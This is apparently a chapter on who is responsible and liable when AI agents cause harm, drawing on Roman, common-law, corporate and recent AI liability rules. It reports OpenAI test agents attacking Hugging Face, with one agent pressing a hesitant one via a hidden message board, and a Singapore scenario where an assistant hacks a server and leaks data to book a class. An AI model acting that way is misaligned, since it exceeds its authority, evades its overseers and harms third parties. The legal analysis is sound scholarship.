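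OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". No human seems to have directed them, but people made decisions before, during and after the attack. The table lists the main decisions. The last comes from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and the rest come from OpenAI's two published accounts.

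| When | Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | Switch off some safeguards, to measure what the models could do | OpenAI, with no team specified |
| Before the tests | Give many agents the same login to a shared software store | OpenAI, with no team specified |
| 27 June | Let a test run continue after a security alert | On-call staff, who advised that nobody needed to stop it |
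| 5–6 July | Take the compromised store offline, withdraw the shared login and warn the store's maker | OpenAI, after its incident responders investigated |
| 7 July | Resume the tests | OpenAI, with no team specified |
| 20–25 July | Tell Hugging Face, go public, and shut down the tests and then the main model involved | OpenAI and its responders |
| By late August | Ask outside investigators to examine only 7–13 July | OpenAI |

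Some people at OpenAI knew more than this list suggests. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The staff who looked into the alert on 27 June also found a message board. Yet OpenAI says the board's existence was not apparent to the leaders who handled the incident in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

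The on-call staff are the easiest people to blame, because theirs is the clearest mistake that can be tied to a specific date and job. But under Jiang and Naumov's test for responsibility, stopping the run on 27 June would not have guaranteed that the attack was prevented, since others could have started new tests the following week. Whoever restarted the tests on 7 July could have prevented this attack by not doing so. However, the test doesn't account for what people knew. Those who restarted the tests may never have heard of the message board, and those who had heard of it may have had no say in the restart. If so, the more serious failure lies with whoever was supposed to make sure such news reached the people in charge.

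If AI agents can't be blameworthy, seven hundred of them bear no more blame than one. At one point an agent hesitated because attacking Hugging Face seemed unauthorised, and another wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. We would blame a person who pressed a hesitant colleague like that, and perhaps the colleague too, but in that case neither agent is to blame. Having more agents only makes it harder to work out what happened, so the people who have to explain it have more work to do.

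Hugging Face can demand an answer from OpenAI as a company instead of choosing among all these people. This is a practical way round Kiener's dilemma, and OpenAI has answered at some length. But a company can write "we" without naming the people who made a decision. METR's outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), does not help here because it is about the agents. Its three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and the week they examined began on the day the tests resumed. Hugging Face therefore has to rely on OpenAI's own account of the decisions people made in May and June.

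## How the law attributes an agent's acts

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, a judge could hold OpenAI liable without finding out who restarted the tests or deciding what sort of thing the seven hundred agents were. Since antiquity, courts have held one party liable for the acts of another, such as a slave, a dog, an employee or a company's officer. *Law-Following AI* observes that modern law is addressed to human beings and protects even animals by imposing duties on people. So some rule must connect an AI agent's acts to a person or an organisation, and the older rules are the obvious place to look for one.

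### The slave who ran a shop

Roman slaves were human beings who could reason and bargain, but Roman law treated them as property. They could not own anything or appear in court as a party. Yet many of them ran businesses, and few people would have given a slave credit if nobody could be made to repay it. The praetors, the magistrates in charge of civil justice, therefore allowed creditors to sue the owner.

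How much the owner had to pay depended on what he had arranged. Many owners let a slave manage a fund, the *peculium*, which legally remained the owner's. If the slave made a contract on his own initiative, the owner was liable only up to the value of this fund, minus whatever the slave owed him, plus anything the owner himself had gained from the deal. Suppose the fund holds 1,000 sesterces, the slave owes his owner 200, and the owner has gained nothing from the deal. A creditor who claims 1,500 gets 800. But if the owner had appointed the slave to manage a shop and the debt arose from the shop's business, the creditor could claim all 1,500, because the creditor had relied on the appointment. An owner who wanted to keep customers from dealing with his manager had to put up a legible notice in front of the shop, and the jurist Ulpian held him liable even if rain had washed the writing off.

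These rules suit an AI agent that buys things. In *The Laws of Robots* (2013), Ugo Pagallo discusses a "digital peculium", a sum set aside to cover a machine's dealings. A user who gives her agent a card with €500 on it has something similar. But a limit is fair to sellers only if they can find out about it, and many people who deal with an AI agent don't even know they are dealing with one.

If a slave stole or damaged something, the owner could either pay for it or surrender the slave to the victim. Gaius, another jurist, wrote that it would be unfair if a slave's wickedness cost the owner more than the loss of the slave. An owner who had known about the wrong and could have stopped it had to pay in full. Surrender compensated the victim because slaves, horribly, had a market price, but an AI agent usually has none. If MJ Rathbun's operator had surrendered the agent's files to Scott Shambaugh,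 Shambaugh would have gained nothing of value, and the operator could have kept a copy.

### The keeper's knowledge

Under traditional common law, anyone who keeps a tiger is liable for the harm it does, however careful they were. A dog's keeper is liable without fault only if they knew that dog was dangerous. The rule for dogs lets people keep useful animals but makes them pay for harm done after they have had a warning. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, cite such rules as evidence that the law can allocate risk without deciding whether an animal has intentions.

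An AI agent resembles a dog in pursuing goals by means that its keeper did not choose. But a dog's bad temper is particular to that dog, while thousands of people may run agents that share a fault because they use the same model. When one of those agents breaks into a server, the developer learns something about all of them, but most users never hear of it. A rule that held keepers liable only for dangers they knew about would excuse those users, and it wouldn't cover the developer, who isn't the keeper. Gervais and Nay also point out that somebody made the design choices behind an AI system's conduct, whereas nobody engineered the dog's objectives.

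### The bus driver who raced

A London omnibus company gave its drivers written orders not to race or obstruct other buses, but one driver pulled across the path of a rival bus and damaged it. In 1862 an English court held the company liable because the driver was doing his job when he disobeyed. Employers are not liable when an employee is on what a judge in 1834 called "a frolic of his own".

The usual reasons for this rule are that the employer profits from the work, can direct it, and is better able to pay or insure. The employer is liable even if it was careful in hiring and training. If the research leader's secretary agent counted as her employee, her ban on sending manuscripts outside the group would not protect her from liability, just as the bus company's written orders did not protect it. A frolic is harder to imagine, since the agent has no errands of its own. A court would instead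 have to decide how far an agent can stray from its task, as the one in the Medicare case did, before the principal stops being liable.

One obstacle to extending employer liability to AI agents is that an employer normally answers for a wrong the employee committed, such as careless driving. An AI agent has no legal duty to take care, so strictly speaking it can't be careless. A court could instead ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been careless. Deterrence is harder to transfer. Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

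A principal might also resemble someone who hires an independent contractor. The hirer is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs unless he controls how the work is done. *Acting with AI* (2026) applies this control test when the user and the agent plan together. It leaves the ordinary rules on defective products to govern cases in which the user treats the system purely as a tool. The control test suits a programmer who edits the agent's plan, but it could also discourage supervision, because a user who supervises closely would be easier to sue than one who never opens the log.

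### Companies and their officers

A corporation can own property and pay damages although it has no mind, but it has always had people to act for it, which limits its use as a precedent for AI agents. Rajagopalan, in an article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that non-human legal persons, from the Roman *universitas* to the Hindu idol, worked through human officeholders who could be found, questioned and replaced under the law. AI agents, by contrast, act themselves but have no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable person holds the post responsible for them.

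Under English law, a company could once be guilty of manslaughter only through a senior individual who was himself guilty. The 1990 prosecution of the company that ran the *Herald of Free Enterprise* failed for this reason. An Act of 2007 instead lets a jury consider how senior managers organised the company's activities. That approach would also work if an AI agent had made the fatal decision, as long as the organisation around it was grossly deficient.

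Arbel et al. (2026) propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. A victim could sue the company, and the AIs would have a reason to avoid liability because they need the company's resources to pursue their goals. But the owners could leave very little money in the company, and its creditors could then recover little, like the creditors of a slave with an empty *peculium*.

### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

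Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, and his colleagues Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph have developed the comparison with animals into a framework. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock explains that it rates AI agents by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated" they are, meaning how closely they are tied to someone who controls them and can answer for them. The examples below are his.

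| | Has an owner | Has no owner |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: an airline's chatbot | Fox: the agent that attacked a volunteer programmer |
| More dangerous | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's crypto wallet |

The model is medieval English law, under which, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, people regulated dangerous dogs through their owners, tolerated foxes and killed wolves, and meant these categories as practical ways to manage risk. Weinstock also admires the 1217 Charter of the Forest, which required people who kept dogs in the royal forests to have three claws cut from each dog's forefoot, and fined them three shillings if they did not. The rule protected the king's deer, so it is a precedent more for limiting what an agent can do than for compensating anyone it harms.

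Weinstock's main proposal is a digital collar that identifies an agent's owner and permissions. A bank's website could turn away agents without one, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy. Some companies will not want collars; Perplexity, for example, declined to label its shopping assistant for Amazon. For agents that can't be traced to anyone, Weinstock suggests creating a legal status like a corporation's and paying victims from insurance pools or public funds.

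The wild half of the table is less convincing than the tame half. Its example of a fox is the agent MJ Rathbun, but the operator turned up within days and could have switched it off at any time. Harvard Magazine describes the Hugging Face attack as a version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI built those agents, ran them and eventually shut them down, so they were more like escaped pit bulls. Weinstock's better examples are hypothetical, such as an agent that keeps running after everyone has forgotten its task, or thousands of layers of agents that nobody can connect to a principal. So far, most agents described as having no owner have had one whom the victim could not find, and collars identifying the owner would help with that.

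### The phantom agent

Gervais and Nay want the law to decide who pays without first discussing what an AI agent is. They separate status (whether something is a legal person with rights), attribution (whose act the law takes something to be, and with what intent) and governance (liability rules, regulation and insurance). They write that "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target," so a court can attribute an AI agent's conduct to a company without giving the agent any status.

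One argument is that intent in law has never depended only on what someone was actually thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. American statutes on electronic contracts likewise bind people to deals their software made while no one was monitoring it, because the decision to deploy the software supplies the intent.

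Gervais and Nay list five factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

- Autonomy and initiative: how far the conduct goes beyond what a human directed.
- Goal persistence: whether the system keeps pursuing an objective when it meets obstacles. (In fifty trials with cascading failures, they found that none of their agents drifted from its goal.)
- Inducement of reliance: whether its designers made it seem trustworthy or caring.
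- Opacity: whether anyone can explain or reconstruct what it did.
- Deployment context: whether it works in a risky field or with vulnerable people.

MJ Rathbun scores high on the first two and on opacity. But opacity is an odd reason to call conduct intentional, because things without intentions, such as a coin in a sealed box, can be opaque too. Opacity can justify requiring the company that controls the system to prove that it took care, and Gervais and Nay suggest that courts might draw adverse inferences when a defendant can't explain its own system. The list therefore mixes evidence of purpose with reasons for protecting victims. Gervais and Nay would answer that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility, so both belong. That answer works for compensation, but it would be unfair to punish the operator for malice because his agent was persistent. They accept that conduct can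 count as intentional in tort law but not in criminal law.

### Five layers of human choice

A court that attributes the act to humans must still decide which ones. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026, PNAS) divides the making and use of an AI system into five layers of human choices. The right-hand column shows how each layer applies to the leaked manuscript.

| Layer | What people choose | The leaked manuscript |
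|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What the system learns to optimise | The developer rewards finished tasks |
| 1. Training | Data and feedback | The developer shapes how it infers who belongs to a group |
| 2. Deployment | Settings, safeguards and audience | The supplier lets it send attachments without asking |
| 3. Use | Instructions | The research leader forbids sending drafts to outsiders |
| 4. Care afterwards | Monitoring and correction | She reads the log on Fridays |

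At each layer, Hilbert wants courts to decide whether the conduct is attributable to the party, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and how large the party's share is. He compares a language model to a die with astronomically many sides. The manufacturer of an ordinary die chooses its shape but not which number comes up, and can warn buyers if a rare run of numbers would be dangerous. Similarly, a developer who did not choose a harmful sentence may still be responsible for making that kind of sentence likely.

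This is a useful guide for an investigation. It also shows why the employer's rule is not enough. Hilbert notes that the rule connects the deployer to the agent but does not clearly reach the company that trained the agent. However, he sometimes relies too heavily on human intentions. He cites Anscombe's remark that people intend the means they take to their ends. When someone delegates, though, the agent takes the means, and a principal who asked for health statistics did not intend a break-in. Foreseeability decides his cases more than intention does. And in the table above, there is a human choice at every layer although nobody chose badly, so tracing an outcome back to people's choices doesn't show that any of them was at fault.

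### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. According to the site's chatbot, customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt paid full price for flights both ways and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund, although one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

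British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The phrase "a separate legal entity", which many retellings attribute to the airline, is the tribunal's own summary of what the argument implied. The airline's actual argument was stranger, because it would also have released companies from liability for their human staff.

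The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Moffatt had no reason to think that one part of the site was more reliable than another. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it was liable for negligent misrepresentation. It had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. (The tribunal also corrected Moffatt's arithmetic by ten dollars, although the fares it lists bear Moffatt out.)

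The tribunal held Air Canada liable for its own carelessness and never treated the chatbot as anyone's agent. That reasoning was enough to decide a case about a wrong sentence on a website, but it would help less if an airline had tested its system thoroughly and an AI agent had then done something unexpected with a passenger's credit card. The tribunal did not learn what kind of chatbot it was, because Air Canada provided no information about it.

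### Three recent answers

California has since passed a statute against the kind of defence Air Canada tried. Assembly Bill 316, signed on 13 October 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, prevents anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, a commentary republished by Mondaq, stress that the law is narrow. It doesn't create strict liability, and defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault. A company that can't blame the agent's autonomy can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do.

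A May 2026 discussion paper shows how hard foreseeability can be to judge. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority brought together lawyers and technologists to study liability for AI agents. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* recounts their example of an AI personal assistant that has to sign its user up for a class at midnight. The server holding her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's personal information. According to its reasoning record, it would normally have checked with her first, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

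Negligence law requires a duty of care, a failure to meet it, and a loss that the failure caused. The company that built the model doesn't know the people whose data leaked, so it is unclear whether it owed them a duty. Foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough in law, but booking a class and attacking a server are very different kinds of act. The victims have no access to the logs, so they can't tell whether the instruction, the deployer's safeguards or the training caused their loss. Lee, Ryan and colleagues do not prescribe a single answer.

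An alternative is to make somebody pay regardless of fault. Companies would still have a reason to test their agents if each paid for the harm its own agent caused. If each incident costs S$10,000, and testing reduces a company's incidents from fifty a year to five, its annual bill falls from S$500,000 to S$50,000. The Business Times objects that a company that tested its agent thoroughly would have the same exposure as one that had not, and so no reason to test. That is mistaken when each company pays for its own agent's harm, but it is true of a common fund to which every company contributes the same amount. The pools that Weinstock and Hilbert suggest would therefore need to charge careless companies more.

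The European Union has chosen liability without fault for some harms. Its revised Product Liability Directive, in force since December 2024, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. Software, including AI, now counts as a product. If a product is defective, its manufacturer must compensate people for death, injury, property damage or loss of private data, even if nobody was careless. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after release. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant need only show that a defect or its causal role is likely, and the manufacturer must then disprove it.

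A patient who fell ill because a clinic's agent postponed her appointment might have a claim under these rules. The colleague whose manuscript leaked would not, because the rules do not cover purely financial loss. Nor would a neighbour whose medical bill went to a stranger, because a breach of privacy alone is not enough. Manufacturers can also avoid liability if the scientific knowledge of the time was insufficient to discover the defect, unless national law excludes this defence. The defence resembles the excuse Matthias gave the manufacturer in his lift example. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault in cases outside the product rules, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

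### Paying without being to blame

Each of these rules can make someone liable who has done nothing wrong, or could easily be extended to do so. Some philosophers find this suspicious because it looks like punishing the innocent. But compensation differs from punishment, because the loss has already happened and somebody will bear it whatever the court decides. If nobody else does, the victim will, and the victim is usually innocent too.

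JOLT Digest explains a formula that American courts often use to test for negligence. A party is negligent if the burden of a precaution is smaller than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss, or B < P × L. Suppose the research leader could have prevented the leak by approving every attachment herself, at a cost of €3,000 a year in lost time. The chance of such a leak was 1 percent a year, and it would cost the colleague €100,000. P × L is €1,000, which is less than the €3,000 burden, so she was not negligent, and under a negligence rule the colleague bears the whole loss. Under strict liability she pays it. She still has no reason to approve every attachment, but she has a reason to buy insurance, which might cost a little over €1,000 a year. She is equally blameless under both rules. The choice between them depends on whether the cost of using AI agents should fall on the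 people who benefit from them or on the people they harm.

So a victim can still be compensated when there is a responsibility gap. The law does not have to settle whether the agent had intentions, just as Roman creditors did not need a theory of slavery. But the claim is worthless unless there is someone identifiable and solvent to pay it.

Criminal law cannot use the same solution so freely, because serious crimes require a guilty mind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent pursues it by committing a crime, with the help of people it hires online. If the helpers don't know what they are part of and the user did not foresee the crime, perhaps nobody has the intent that the crime requires. Krook would fill this gap partly with strict liability for users and hired helpers where the risks are common knowledge.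 A fine for ignoring a well-known danger may be reasonable, but sending a delivery driver to prison when he had no idea what was in the parcel would recreate the moral crumple zone.

Compensation is also not an explanation. Hilbert mentions the American vaccine injury fund as a model, and reports that roughly 60 percent of its awards come through settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. Families get their money sooner this way, but some never learn what happened. A fund for harm by AI agents could compensate the colleague for his lost discovery on the same terms, but he would still be waiting for the research leader to call him back. On Kiener's account, she owes him that call whether or not anyone has paid.
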